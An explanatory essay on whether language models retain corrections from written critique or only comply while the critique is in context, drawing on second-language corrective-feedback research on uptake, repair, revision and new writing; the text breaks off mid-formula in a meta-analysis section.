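# Do Language Models Learn from Written Critique or Only Comply with It?

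## What it would mean for a model to learn from a critique

Written critique is one of the most common ways to change what a language model produces. A language model is a program that generates text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a critique is written feedback in ordinary language that says what is wrong with a text or an answer. Users give critiques in conversation, and developers also use them in training. The answer after a critique is usually better than the one before it, but it is much less clear when the improvement reflects a lasting change in behaviour and when it is a local edit that depends on the critique still being in the model's input. Applied linguists have debated a closely related question about human learners since the 1990s.

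In an invented example, a user asks a model to summarise local election figures. The model writes that turnout rose by 10 percent, from 40 percent to 50 percent. The user replies that the summary has confused two measures, because a move from 40 to 50 percent is a rise of ten percentage points, or of 25 percent. The model responds with an apology, thanks and a new version in which turnout rises by ten percentage points.

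The new sentence is correct, but an observer who has seen only this exchange doesn't know whether the model will repeat the confusion when the conversation moves on to turnout in the next district, when the user asks for another summary in a new conversation the next morning, or when it writes about a mortgage rate that went from 4 to 5 percent. The apology doesn't settle this, because a model can apologize whether or not it later repeats the mistake.

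### Context and weights

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probabilities depend on the context, which is the text the model is processing, including earlier turns of the conversation. They also depend on the weights, which are numbers inside the model that change during training but stay fixed during a conversation.

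Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a "working memory". Anthropic's tutorial for beginners, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, puts the limit for current flagship models at a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and explains that the model processes the whole context again on every new turn. So when the model in the example writes its second summary, its input includes the figures, the faulty sentence and the user's explanation of the fault. All of these are still in the input ten turns later, unless something has removed them.

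Let P(y | x; W₀) be the probability that a model with weights W₀ gives answer y to task x. Once a critique c is in the conversation, the model answers from P(y | c, x; W₀), where the context has grown but the weights are the same. If the user then opens a new conversation containing only the task, the model again answers from P(y | x; W₀), the distribution that produced the original error. It may answer correctly this time, because sampling can draw different answers from the same distribution, but its chance of doing so is the same as before the critique.

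Training gives a third expression, P(y | x; W₁), with new weights and no critique in the input. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses this contrast to study facts. It questions a model trained on a fact without supplying the fact's text, so any effect must come from the weights, and compares the answers with those the original model gives when the fact is in its prompt.

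Developers keep training and use apart on purpose. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how developers usually train, freeze, evaluate and deploy a model, then release later updates as separate versions. Freezing means that evaluators test the same model that users will get. Changing the weights is also expensive and risky. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the training infrastructure, the risk that new training will overwrite old abilities, and the new round of safety checks that every update requires. The drawback of freezing is that a coding assistant, in the Oxford group's example, can repeat a mistake on the same project after a hundred corrections.

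There are marginal exceptions. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) is a research demonstration of a model editing its own weights. In a commercial example, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model on pooled user responses and releases new weights as often as every five hours. Each update still requires a separate training run on billions of tokens from many users and a set of tests before release, so one person's complaint does not change the weights immediately.

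### Three places for a correction

A correction can therefore sit in the context, in stored notes that software puts back into the context, or in the weights.

A correction held only in the context lasts as long as its text stays there, which can be shorter than the conversation. When a long conversation nears the context limit, some applications replace the full history with a summary written by the model. Anthropic calls this step compaction, and it may drop details such as a remark about percentage points made two hours earlier. If the confusion then returns, the reason is that the remark is no longer in the model's input, which is different from forgetting in the human sense.

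Stored notes carry a correction from one conversation to another. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, begins each session with a fresh context, then loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. In the documentation, Anthropic advises users to add an entry when the model makes the same mistake a second time. It also warns that the model treats these notes as context and may not follow them, and that long files reduce adherence. ChatGPT has a similar system that takes less effort from the user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process compiles notes from past chats, which can include instructions about how to respond.

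Notes make it easy to misread a test. In later sections, a fresh session means a new conversation with none of the earlier text in the context. Opening a new chat window does not guarantee one, since the software may add relevant information from past conversations, according to OpenAI's help pages. Suppose the user in the example returns the next morning and the model handles percentage points perfectly. A line in a notes file could fully explain this. If so, the model is answering from P(y | n, x; W₀) in the notation above, where n is the note.

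Tablan and colleagues, whose company sells a memory system of this kind, write that the system learns without any change to the weights. That is a fair description of the system as a whole, but the model inside it is unchanged. Anyone can delete the note and get the old behaviour back, or give the note to a different model. Much of the disagreement about whether this counts as learning goes away if writers specify that the product retained the correction and the model did not. The term "in-context learning" needs similar clarification. Many researchers use it for any adaptation to the text in front of a model, which is a real ability, but the term doesn't specify what happens when the text is gone.

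A correction in the weights needs no reminder and applies to every conversation with that version of the model. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models when the user has left the relevant setting on, so a conversation can indirectly change the weights. A bad correction is harder to undo there than in a notes file. The Oxford group points out that somebody can delete a harmful retrieved document, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from the weights.

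### Four claims and what each requires

Most of the vocabulary for describing what follows a critique comes from research on language teaching. *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (Lyster and Ranta, 1997) uses *uptake* for whatever a student says in immediate response to a teacher's correction. *Repair* is uptake that fixes the error the teacher corrected. A student who just says "yes", repeats the mistake, makes a different one or fixes half of it has shown uptake without repair. The model's apology alone would also have been uptake without repair, but the new sentence about turnout counts as repair.

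*Acquisition* is a lasting change in what a learner produces unaided on new material. Psychologists who study memory make the same distinction using different terms. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "learning" only for relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer, and "performance" for what an observer can measure during or just after instruction. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention in people as maintaining knowledge and skills over weeks, months and years, and transfer as the ability to apply them beyond the situations used in training.

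Transfer means almost the same thing for models as for people, namely that the corrected behaviour appears on tasks the critique did not mention. The definition of retention needs adjusting, because time alone does not change frozen weights. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) count a difference between learners as a learning effect if it has some permanence across time or if it survives the removal of whatever produced it. Only the second condition is a useful test for a model, so *retention* here means that the corrected behaviour appears when the critique is no longer in the context.

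With these terms, "the model learned from the critique" splits into four claims of rising strength.

| Claim | Where the critique is | Task | What an observer would have to see in the turnout case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repaired the text | In the context | The criticised summary | The revised text gives a rise of ten percentage points |
| It kept to the correction while the critique was in view | In the context | New summaries later in the same conversation | The two measures stay apart for other districts |
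| It retained the correction without the critique | Absent, with no stored notes | New turnout summaries in fresh sessions | The confusion is rarer than it was before the critique |
| It transferred the correction | Absent, with no stored notes | Tasks the critique did not mention | Mortgage rates and vaccination coverage come out right too |

The disappearance of an error is weak evidence of repair, even though repair seems the easiest level to test because it takes only a comparison of two versions. The model could have removed the error by dropping the sentence about the rise, or by writing that turnout "went up". *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (Šekrst and Kovačić, 2026) cites Schachter's 1974 demonstration that learners, too, may avoid structures they find difficult, and so write accurately without having mastered them. The remedy at every level is to set tasks that require the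 disputed form and to count correct uses as well as mistakes.

To show that the model kept to the correction, an observer needs to see further chances to make the error in the same conversation and know that the critique was still in context each time. If compaction had removed the critique, a later success would need some other explanation. A single success shows little in any case. If the model confuses the two measures in three out of ten summaries without a critique, seven correct summaries out of ten after one are no improvement.

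That baseline matters even more for retention. The observer has to sample many answers to comparable tasks, with the memory features switched off, before and after whatever is supposed to have changed the model. They also have to record which version of the model gave the answers, because a new release could arrive between the two measurements. The test is needed only after training, because a frozen model without notes has the same weights and no critique in its context, so its chance of error cannot have changed.

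Testing transfer requires deciding how different the new task should be. Turnout in another country is barely a new task. Vaccination coverage that falls from 80 to 60 percent is a better one, because the subject is different and the numbers go down (by 20 percentage points, or 25 percent). A fair test also includes cases where the correction should not apply. If a shop's sales rise from 400 to 500 units, the increase is 25 percent, and a model that writes "percentage points" here has learned the phrase but not the distinction. A model that can still see the critique may also apply it sensibly to mortgage rates, which the user never mentioned. That shows that the model read the critique broadly but doesn't show that the model retained it, so evidence for the fourth claim must come from a new task done without the critique in view.

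The claims are ordered from weak to strong, but they are not a series of stages. Soderstrom and Bjork point out that people can learn a good deal while their performance doesn't improve at all. Similarly, training might change a model's later answers even if its immediate revision was poor.

### What language learners can and cannot stand in for

Applied linguistics is useful here because its researchers have had to infer for decades whether a corrected sentence shows a change in the person who produced it. Corder warned in 1967, as Šekrst and Kovačić recount, that a correct form may be imitation, and so is poor evidence that the learner has taken in the rule. Lyster and Ranta, who recorded only what students said directly after a correction, called any claim about learning from their data speculative. In *Assessing the effectiveness of interactional feedback for L2 acquisition*, a review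 of how researchers measure the effects of correction on second-language learners, Nassaji (2020) writes that whether feedback works for learning has been a central and challenging question throughout the field's history. Researchers have responded by designing studies that separate revised texts from new texts and immediate tests from later ones. They have also found that successful revision need not predict learning, which a later section discusses.

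Human learners differ from deployed models in that their memory changes during the lesson. A student who mechanically repeats the teacher's phrase has still heard it, said it and stored some trace of the episode, and the dispute is over how much remains and in what form. A deployed model's weights do not change during the conversation. It can give a flawless revision, explain the difference between percent and percentage points at length, and still start the next fresh session exactly where it started the last one. So while a good revision is uncertain evidence of change in a student, it is no evidence of change in a frozen model's weights, which stay the same throughout.

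Within a conversation, a model has an easier task than a student. A student who writes a new essay a week later has to recall the teacher's comment, but a model has the comment in its input for every token it writes, which is more like sitting an exam with the marked script open on the desk. Even if the conversation lasts for days, good behaviour later in it is therefore like passing an easier test than a delayed post-test, which researchers give learners on new material one or more weeks after the feedback.

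An experimenter can run the same model weights on the same task many times with the critique and many times without it, and can delete the critique from the context between answers. A teacher cannot do this with a student, because there is no way to return the student to the moment before the correction.

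## How learners respond to a correction, and what the response predicts

A learner reacts to a correction within seconds, while a lasting change may take weeks to show, so the reaction is much easier to record. Several later studies classify these reactions with a scheme from Lyster and Ranta. They analysed 27 lessons, totalling 18.3 hours, from four French immersion classes in primary schools near Montreal. Children in these classes study subjects such as science and maths in French. Lyster and Ranta left out formal grammar lessons because they wanted to see how teachers handle errors while the class is talking about something else. The teachers knew that the study was about classroom interaction, but not that it was about correction.

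### The error treatment sequence

The scheme's basic unit is a sequence that starts with a student's error. The teacher either gives feedback or continues with the topic. After feedback, the student either reacts to it, which is called uptake, or the conversation moves on. The uptake may repair the error, or it may leave something still wrong, which Lyster and Ranta call "needs-repair". In that case the teacher can give more feedback, and the sequence repeats. After a repair, teachers often add a word of approval or repeat the corrected phrase before the lesson continues.

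The researchers counted only errors of language. When one student gave the wrong year for the invention of a chocolate biscuit, the teacher corrected the date, but the researchers did not count the mistake. Critiques of language models often concern facts or reasoning, so applying the scheme to models often means extending it to errors it did not cover.

The teachers used six types of feedback. Two of them give the student the correct form and four withhold it.

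| Feedback | What the teacher does | Gives the correct form? | Times used | Followed by uptake | Followed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | Says the student's phrase again without the error | Yes | 375 | 31% | 18% |
| Elicitation | Draws the form out, for example by starting a sentence and pausing | No | 94 | 100% | 46% |
| Clarification request | Says "Pardon?" or asks what the student means | No | 73 | 88% | 27% |
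| Metalinguistic feedback | Comments on the form or asks about it ("Is it feminine?") | No | 58 | 86% | 45% |
| Explicit correction | Gives the form and makes clear that the student's version was wrong | Yes | 50 | 50% | 36% |
| Repetition of the error | Repeats the mistake, usually with an intonation that highlights it | No | 36 | 78% | 31% |

Repair comes in four kinds. In one science lesson, a student asked a question that referred to a groundhog with the masculine pronoun *celui*. The teacher said only "Pardon?", and the student asked the question again with the feminine *celle*. This is self-repair, because the student found the form without help. In another lesson, a student said *à pied* ("on foot") but meant "with my foot". The teacher supplied *avec mon pied* and the student said it back, which is repair by repetition. The other two kinds are incorporation, in which the student builds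 the teacher's form into a longer sentence, and peer-repair, in which a classmate supplies the form.

There are six kinds of needs-repair response: acknowledgment (usually just "yes"), the same error, a different error, partial repair, hesitation, and an off-target reply, which responds to the teacher but avoids the language point being corrected, without adding new errors.

### How often students repaired their errors

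The students took 3,268 turns, and 1,104 of these contained an error or still needed repair. Teachers gave feedback on 686 of them, or 62 percent. Uptake followed 55 percent of feedback turns, and repair followed 27 percent. Measured against all errors, the repair rate was only 17 percent.

Recasts made up more than half of all feedback, and 18 percent of them led to repair, compared with 46 percent of elicitations. Some of this gap comes from how conversation works, so the gap alone doesn't show that elicitation is more effective. A teacher who says "The dog can..." and waits is asking for an answer, whereas a recast doesn't require the student to say anything, and the teacher often keeps talking after it. In three quarters of the cases with no uptake, the teacher had moved the topic on.

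Afitska's (2015) research review, *Role of focus-on-form instruction, corrective feedback and uptake in second language classrooms*, reports that Nabei and Swain re-examined an earlier study in which learners had taken up only 10 percent of recasts. When they excluded the recasts that left learners no room or no reason to reply, the figure rose to 35 percent.

Teachers also choose their feedback to suit the student. In Yoshida's interviews, summarised by Afitska, teachers said they would use elicitation or metalinguistic feedback when they thought learners could work out the correct form themselves. If the Montreal teachers did the same, they used elicitation on errors that students could already fix, which gave it an advantage over other kinds of feedback. Of the four Montreal teachers, the one with the most proficient students recast least (39 percent of feedback turns, against 60 to 68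 percent for the other three) and got the most uptake (70 percent, against 43 to 50 percent). Lyster and Ranta attribute both results to the students' proficiency.

The rates also vary considerably between classrooms. Suzuki's *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake in Adult ESL Classrooms* applied the scheme to 21 hours of English lessons for adults in New York and found a mix of feedback similar to Montreal's, but very different rates of uptake after some types. Lyster and Mori's *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance* compared French and Japanese immersion classes. The largest share of repairs came after prompts (the four kinds of feedback that withhold the correct form) in the French classes, but after recasts in the Japanese classes. A low repair rate may therefore reflect classroom habits as much as the students themselves.

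### Repeating a form and producing it

Lyster and Ranta doubted that all repairs are equally good signs that a student has noticed the correction. A student can repeat a teacher's words without realising they were a correction, especially after a recast, because teachers also repeat students' correct sentences to confirm them. When one student said *l'eau érable* for maple sap, the teacher replied *L'eau d'érable* and added *C'est bien* ("good"), so the student could reasonably have heard only praise.

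Other studies suggest that learners miss many corrections. Panova and Lyster (2002), in *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom*, describe a study by Roberts, who showed three adult learners of Japanese a video of a lesson they had attended and asked them to point out the teacher's feedback. Each learner found between 24 and 46 percent of it. Most of the feedback consisted of recasts.

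For this reason Lyster and Ranta counted the repairs again, keeping only self-repair and peer-repair, which they call student-generated. This left 100 of the 184 repairs. In the first count, recasts had produced the most repairs of any feedback type because teachers used them so often. In the second count they produced none, and elicitation led with 43. The zero follows from the definition, since a student cannot be the first to produce a form that the teacher has just said.

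The argument for treating the two kinds of repair differently is that students have to retrieve a form from memory when they generate it themselves, but not when they repeat it. Panova and Lyster call repetition redundant because the teacher has already started and finished the repair. Lyster and Ranta suggest that generating the form may help students by making retrieval more automatic and by pushing them to revise their assumptions about how the language works.

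However, students can only retrieve what they already know. In an example from Lyster's earlier research, a student described part of a formal letter as "the thing at the bottom". The teacher repeated the phrase, and the student replaced it with "the final closing". The student already knew the better term but needed a prompt to use it. Student-generated repair is therefore good evidence that a student knows a form, but weaker evidence that the correction taught it.

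### Does the response predict development?

Mackey and Philp (1998), in *Conversational interaction and second language development*, studied how two groups of English learners formed questions. One group took part in conversation, and the other had the same kind of conversation plus intensive recasts. Among the more advanced learners, the recasts seemed to increase the use of more difficult question forms, even though these learners usually did not repeat the recasts and seldom changed what they had said. Mackey and Philp concluded that the immediate responses "may be red herrings".

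This result covers only short-term development. Lyster and Ranta (2013), in *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research*, also object that the two conditions overlapped, because many recasts worked as requests for confirmation, which the comparison group also received. This objection weakens the claim that recasts are better than other kinds of feedback, but it has less effect on the observation that learners can improve without visibly taking up a correction.

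McDonough and Mackey (2006), in *Responses to recast*, looked more closely at what learners did after a recast. Over nine weeks, 58 university students in Thailand carried out communication tasks with native speakers of English and took four tests. Learners of English tend to acquire question forms in a fixed order, and the tests showed whether a student had reached a higher stage. The researchers separated immediate repetition of a recast from what they call primed production. Sorin (2007), in *Evaluation of McDonough & Mackey (2006) by Sorin*, defines this as a new utterance that uses the structure of the recast, either straight away or within six turns.

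Suppose a student asks "Where he is going?" and hears the recast "Where is he going?" Saying it back immediately is repetition. Asking "What is she carrying?" a few turns later is primed production, because the student has reused the word order in a new sentence. In the Thai data, recasts and primed production both predicted development, but immediate repetition was not associated with it.

This fits the idea that repetition takes little effort, but it does not establish that primed production causes development. A student who is about to reach the next stage anyway may be better at reusing the structure, so primed production may be an early sign of progress already under way.

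The best evidence that uptake predicts learning comes from Loewen's *Incidental Focus on Form and Second Language Learning* (2005). Loewen observed 17 hours of lessons in 12 classes at a language school in Auckland and identified 491 episodes in which the conversation turned briefly to a point of language. He then tested learners with items made from the episodes they had taken part in. They recalled the point correctly or partly correctly nearly 60 percent of the time after one day and 50 percent after two weeks. Successful uptake during the episode significantly predicted a correct answer.

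Two weeks is long enough to rule out simple echoing, so this is evidence that a good response can go with lasting recall. But the test only asked learners to recall the point that had come up in class, not to use it on new material. The points also arose unplanned, so nobody could test the learners on them beforehand. A learner who already half knew a word would be more likely both to use it correctly in the lesson and to remember it two weeks later.

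Other studies had results similar to Loewen's. In a study by McDonough that Afitska reviews, learners who rephrased their sentences in a more accurate or complex way after feedback were more likely to use those forms again. Panova and Lyster cite a very small study by Nobuyoshi and Ellis, in which learners who corrected themselves when asked to clarify improved more than one who did not change what he had said.

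These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Loewen counted all kinds of successful uptake and tested whether learners remembered particular items, while McDonough and Mackey looked specifically at repetition of recasts and tested whether learners had moved to a higher stage of grammar. A learner could easily remember a corrected word without changing how they form questions.

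If producing a form drives learning, learners who receive prompts should improve more than learners who receive recasts. Lyster made this prediction, and in 2013 Lyster and Ranta reported that experiments had supported it only in part. In one, children in immersion classes did better with prompts on written tests but equally well with either kind of feedback on spoken tests. In another, prompts worked better than recasts only for learners who started with low scores. Chinese university students gained more from prompts than from recasts on regular past-tense forms, but not on irregular ones.

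Lyster and Izquierdo (2009) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the prediction. Their learners could revise what they had said after a prompt but not after a recast, yet both groups improved equally. The recast group had produced no repairs, so an observer who judged them by their responses would have concluded that the feedback had failed. Lyster and Ranta suggest that recasts work differently, through repeated exposure to correct examples. They also insist, in reply to critics who had accused them of treating uptake as a measure of learning, that "instances of uptake are not instances of learning".

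According to Šekrst and Kovačić, Nassaji's review similarly holds that a repair may show that the learner has noticed the feedback in some way, but may also be mechanical repetition. On this evidence, an immediate repair is a weak predictor of learning. It deserves more weight when the learner supplied the form or used it in a new sentence, but researchers still need a later test, preferably on new material, as in the writing studies in the next section.

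### Coding a model's reply

The same scheme can sort a language model's replies to a critique. Suppose a model writes in a summary that turnout rose "by 10 percent, from 40 to 50 percent" and that the share of postal votes rose "by 5 percent, from 20 to 25 percent". Both increases should be in percentage points. One user writes only that the summary describes the increases wrongly and asks the model to fix it, without giving the correct form. Another gives the correct form for turnout, writing that it rose by 10 percentage points, not 10 percent, but doesn't mention postal votes.

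The table shows four invented replies and what an observer could infer from each.

| The model's reply | Code | After the critique that withholds the form | After the critique that supplies the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks the user and promises to be more careful with figures | Acknowledgment | Nothing about whether the model can fix the error | Nothing about whether the model can fix the error |
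| Apologises and writes a new summary with "10 percent" and "5 percent" still in it | Same error | The model may not have located the fault | The model failed to use an answer that was in its context |
| Writes "ten percentage points" for turnout but leaves postal votes at "5 percent" | Partial repair | The model can produce the right form but applied it to only one of the two cases | The model may only have copied the user's phrase |
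| Writes "ten percentage points" and "five percentage points" | Self-generated repair, except for turnout in the last column | The model could already make the distinction | Only the change to postal votes goes beyond copying |

The third reply shows most clearly how much the critique matters. Its wording is identical in both columns, but the model had to come up with "percentage points" itself after the first critique, whereas the second critique contained the phrase. The correct turnout figure in the fourth reply has the same problem. To judge what the model can do, an observer should therefore set aside whatever the critique supplied and look at the rest of the revision, which here is the postal votes.

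Failures, by contrast, are more informative when the critique gives the answer. A model that repeats an error after a vague critique may not have known what the user meant, but that can't explain why it repeats the error after being told the answer.

A critique can also give away the answer without stating it. If a model answers "true" to a true-or-false question and the user says it is wrong, only one answer is left. The reply "false" would count as self-generated, but it carries as little information as repeating a correction the user had stated.

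Two of the classroom measures are much less useful for models. The first is the rate of uptake. Students often say nothing after a correction, so a response is informative, but a chat model replies to every message. The second is primed production, which predicted development in the Thai students. A model might write "percentage points" correctly for another district six turns later, but the user's correction is still in its context, so this isn't evidence of retention.

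## Revised texts and new texts in studies of language learners

In conversation, a learner's reply to a correction is hard to separate from the learner's next sentence, so the classroom studies had to infer a lot from small signs. The two are easier to separate in writing. A teacher can return an essay with corrections, collect a revised text, and later ask for an essay on another subject. The revised text shows what the student can do with the corrections, and the new text shows what the student writes without them. By the early 1990s researchers had studied both kinds of text but disagreed about which could show that correction works.

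### Truscott's case and Ferris's reply

Truscott (1996), in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, argued that teachers of second-language (L2) writing should stop correcting grammar. He defined grammar correction as correcting errors to improve a student's ability to write accurately, so a correction that improves only the current essay has failed. He did not object to comments on content, organisation or clarity, which make up a large part of what people write to language models.

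Truscott's evidence came mostly from studies of new writing. Semke followed learners of German for ten weeks. Some received comments on content, some corrections, and some both, while others had to correct errors the teacher had pointed out. The groups ended up equally accurate, and those who got only comments on content wrote more fluently. Kepner compared corrections with comments on content in Spanish classes and found no difference in accuracy after twelve weeks. Robb, Ross and Shortreed tried four kinds of feedback, from full corrections down to a count of the errors in each line, and these groups didn't differ at the end of the course either. That study had no group without feedback, so Truscott proposed treating the students who got only the count as a control group. They make a weak control group, because a student who knows that line four contains two errors can still look for them.

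Fathman and Whalley showed that students produce better final drafts when a teacher comments on the earlier ones. Truscott called this result interesting and valuable, but he set such revision studies aside because they didn't address whether the same students would write better in future. He also rejected a study by Lalande that compared a new method of correction with a traditional one. Because both groups had received corrections, he wrote, the finding that one method was "better than" the other could just as well mean that it was "less harmful than" the other.

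Truscott also gave reasons to expect correction to fail, which Van Beuningen (2010) reviews in *Corrective Feedback in L2 Writing*. He argued that correction produces at best "pseudolearning", a superficial knowledge of rules that doesn't feed into ordinary language use. He also argued that learners acquire structures in a fairly fixed order, and that teachers don't know enough about that order to time their corrections. Truscott thought correction did harm as well, because it used up time that students could have spent writing and made them afraid of difficult constructions.

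According to *A research synthesis of unfocused feedback studies in the L2 writing classroom*, Ferris replied in 1999 that this conclusion was premature because the studies behind it were not comparable. Truscott had already argued that the differences between the studies supported his case. Correction had failed across different languages, levels of proficiency, forms of correction and kinds of teaching, so no single one of these factors could explain the failure. This reasoning holds only if the studies don't share a weakness that could explain it instead. Van Beuningen attributes the conflicting results of the early research to design problems, such as missing control groups and groups that spent different amounts of time on the task.

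Ferris and Truscott also made opposite predictions. Ferris expected correction to work best on "treatable" errors, which break a rule that a teacher can state, as many article errors do. Ferris considered word choice less treatable because it is idiosyncratic. Truscott thought that if correction helped at all, it would help with separate items such as spelling and vocabulary, and not with grammar, which is an interconnected system. Both called for better experiments, and the debate has continued after many more were run. Mohebbi observes in *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues* that almost every article on feedback and L2 writing still refers to Truscott's 1996 paper.

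### Underlined errors and a new story

*Error correction, revision, and learning* (Truscott and Hsu, 2008) examined both revised and new texts by the same students. The students wrote a narrative in class and revised it in the next class. Half of them worked from a copy with the errors underlined, and the other half revised without feedback. A week later, all of them wrote a new narrative.

Both groups reread and revised their first narrative, so the only planned difference between them was the underlining. The underline group revised much more successfully, but when Truscott and Hsu compared error rates in the first narrative and the new one, the change was "virtually identical" in the two groups.

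Underlining has the same limit as a spoken prompt, since students have to supply the correct form themselves and mostly have to know it already. Truscott cited a finding by Frantzen and Rissel that learners who are told exactly where an error is usually can't work out what is wrong. Many of the faults that students repair after underlining will therefore be what Corder called mistakes, which are slips in using something already known, rather than errors, which come from a gap in knowledge. A learner who writes "she go" in a hurry will fix it once somebody underlines it, but may write it again the next time they are rushed.

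Truscott and Hsu found that underlining led students to make more repairs but brought no extra learning on average. They concluded that successful revision "is not a predictor of learning", but their group averages don't quite establish that, because the students who revised best might still have improved most. Testing that would mean comparing each student's revision with the same student's later writing. Loewen came closer to this with spoken corrections by checking whether successful uptake in an episode predicted recall of the same point.

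Bruton (2009), in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*, accepted that the students seemed not to have improved, but argued that the conclusion was true "for the wrong reasons". Van Beuningen describes the problem as a ceiling effect, since the first narratives contained very few errors and left the students little room to improve.

Students with so few errors could still differ dramatically in revision because a revision study counts what happens to errors already on the page, and the underline group had every one of them marked. A new narrative contains new errors. Suppose a student makes four errors per 100 words and learns to avoid a quarter of them. The rate falls to three, but a slightly harder story could easily push it back to four.

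If Bruton is right, the experiment leaves open whether underlining can teach anything. But the revision studies still wouldn't show that learners had learned from correction. Van Beuningen, who believes that correction works, agrees with Truscott and Hsu that evidence of learning requires "a comparison between two independently written works".

### Two control groups and a check for avoidance

In the most informative of these experiments, Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012) studied 268 pupils in Dutch secondary schools (*Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing*). Most came from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese families and had lived in the Netherlands from a young age. After a short biology lesson, the pupils wrote about a biological topic, which kept their attention on content while the researchers measured their language.

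In *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*, Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned the pupils in each class to four groups. In the second week, one group received direct correction, which supplied the right form for every error. Another received indirect correction, in which a code marked each error and the pupil had to find the right form. Both groups then revised their texts. A third group revised without any feedback, and a fourth wrote an additional text instead of revising. All four groups wrote new texts one week and four weeks after the correction.

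The third group, which edited its own work, is a no-critique control, and a test of a model's revisions needs one too. Pupils who reread their own work will find some errors on their own, and the habit of checking might carry over to the next text. If the corrected pupils had improved only because they spent a lesson going over their writing, the self-editing group would have improved just as much.

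The fourth group addresses Truscott's complaint that correction wastes time. If a lesson spent writing something new improves accuracy as much as one spent on corrections, teachers may as well drop the corrections. This group also got extra practice at the kind of task used in the tests, so familiarity with the task can't easily explain an advantage in the corrected groups. Neither control rules out the possibility that pupils who had just received a page of corrections knew somebody was checking their language, and may have taken more care over the next text without knowing any more Dutch.

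Both corrected groups were more accurate than the control groups in revision, and they remained so in new texts at one and four weeks. Only direct correction improved grammar in new writing, while indirect correction helped most with non-grammatical errors such as spelling and punctuation. Once a code has pointed to a misspelled word, a pupil can look up or remember the spelling, but a code for "word order" is not much help to a pupil who doesn't know the correct order. The gains in grammar count against Truscott's prediction that correction could never improve it.

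These gains would mean little if the pupils had just stopped attempting difficult sentences. Suppose a teacher marks a pupil's Dutch subordinate clauses wrong because the pupil keeps putting the verb in the middle instead of at the end. The pupil's errors per 100 words will fall whether the pupil learns the rule or starts writing short main clauses instead.

Truscott had cited an experiment by Sheppard as evidence that correction makes students' writing less complex. Students whose errors were corrected used significantly fewer subordinate clauses by the end of the course, while those who received comments on content showed no significant change. But as Truscott noted, the difference between the two groups was not itself significant, so this is weak evidence that correction caused the drop. Two other studies, by Chandler and by Robb and colleagues, found no loss of complexity, but neither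 had an uncorrected group.

Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken therefore measured the structural complexity and the variety of vocabulary in the new texts. The corrected pupils' writing was no simpler than that of the controls, so a general avoidance of difficult language is unlikely to explain their accuracy. A pupil could still have avoided one troublesome construction and used others of similar complexity, which overall measures wouldn't detect.

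The setting may also have helped, because these pupils heard and read Dutch all day and so had many chances to notice the corrected forms again before the later tests. Van Beuningen and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to a foreign-language class, where students meet the language mainly in lessons. In a similar earlier experiment by the same three researchers, pupils who received direct correction did better than the control groups in a new text, but those who received indirect correction did not.

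### Corrections removed before rewriting

Students who receive the correct forms can produce a good revised text by copying them. To guard against this, Karim (2024), in *Effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback on non-grammatical accuracy*, provided direct corrections on photocopies of the students' texts, which the students had ten minutes to read. Karim then collected the photocopies, returned the unmarked originals and gave the students half an hour to rewrite.

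The 53 participants were adults learning English in Canada. Karim randomly assigned them to receive direct correction, underlining, underlining with hints about the rule, or no feedback. They wrote a story from pictures in each of three successive weeks and revised each story after receiving any feedback. In week six, after a two-week gap, they wrote a fourth story. The three feedback groups received feedback three times, whereas Truscott and Hsu and the Dutch researchers had given it once.

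Even without the photocopies, the direct group removed about 22 of its 28.5 errors per 100 words in the first revision, or nearly four fifths. The control group, which received no feedback, removed 5.6 of its 20.7, or about a quarter. Someone who compared only a corrected student's drafts before and after revision would therefore also have credited the correction with errors that students remove on their own.

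With the corrections taken away, the students couldn't copy them, but they had read them minutes earlier and were rewriting the sentences that had been corrected. A student who remembered that the third sentence needed "bought" could fix it without knowing when to use "bought" in another story.

For new texts, the paper reports only non-grammatical errors, which for Karim meant errors in word choice, spelling, capital letters and punctuation. In the second and third revisions, the direct and underline-only groups cut these errors by 5.1 to 6.5 per 100 words, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 in the control group. These gains did not carry over to new stories, where the groups did not differ significantly in improvement from one story to the next or from the first to the last. The control group, which received no feedback, improved the most on average from the second story to the third and from the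 third to the fourth.

This result is worse for correction than Truscott had predicted, since he had allowed that correction might help with these kinds of error. The result is also noisy. Each group had only 12 to 14 students, and individuals varied so much that the study could easily have missed an advantage of less than three or four errors per 100 words. The groups also started at different levels, with 28.5 errors per 100 words in the first story for the direct group and only 18 for the group with underlining and hints. Karim therefore compared improvements instead of raw error rates, but a group that makes more errors has more room to improve. It may also have had an unusually bad first day, in which case some of its later improvement would have happened without correction.

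### Combining the studies

A meta-analysis, which averages results across many studies, can reduce the noise. Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023), in *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy*, gathered 52 studies and dropped two whose effects were implausibly large. The studies used different tests and scales, so the researchers first had to put the results into a common unit. For each group they calculated

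g = c × (M₂ − M₁) / s

where M₁ is the group's average score before the feedback, M₂ is its average score afterwards, and s is the standard deviation of the individual students' changes. The factor c corrects a bias in small samples and is roughly 1 − 3/(4n − 5) for a group of n students. The effect of the feedback is then the difference between the corrected group (T) and the control group (C):

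dint = g(T) − g(C)

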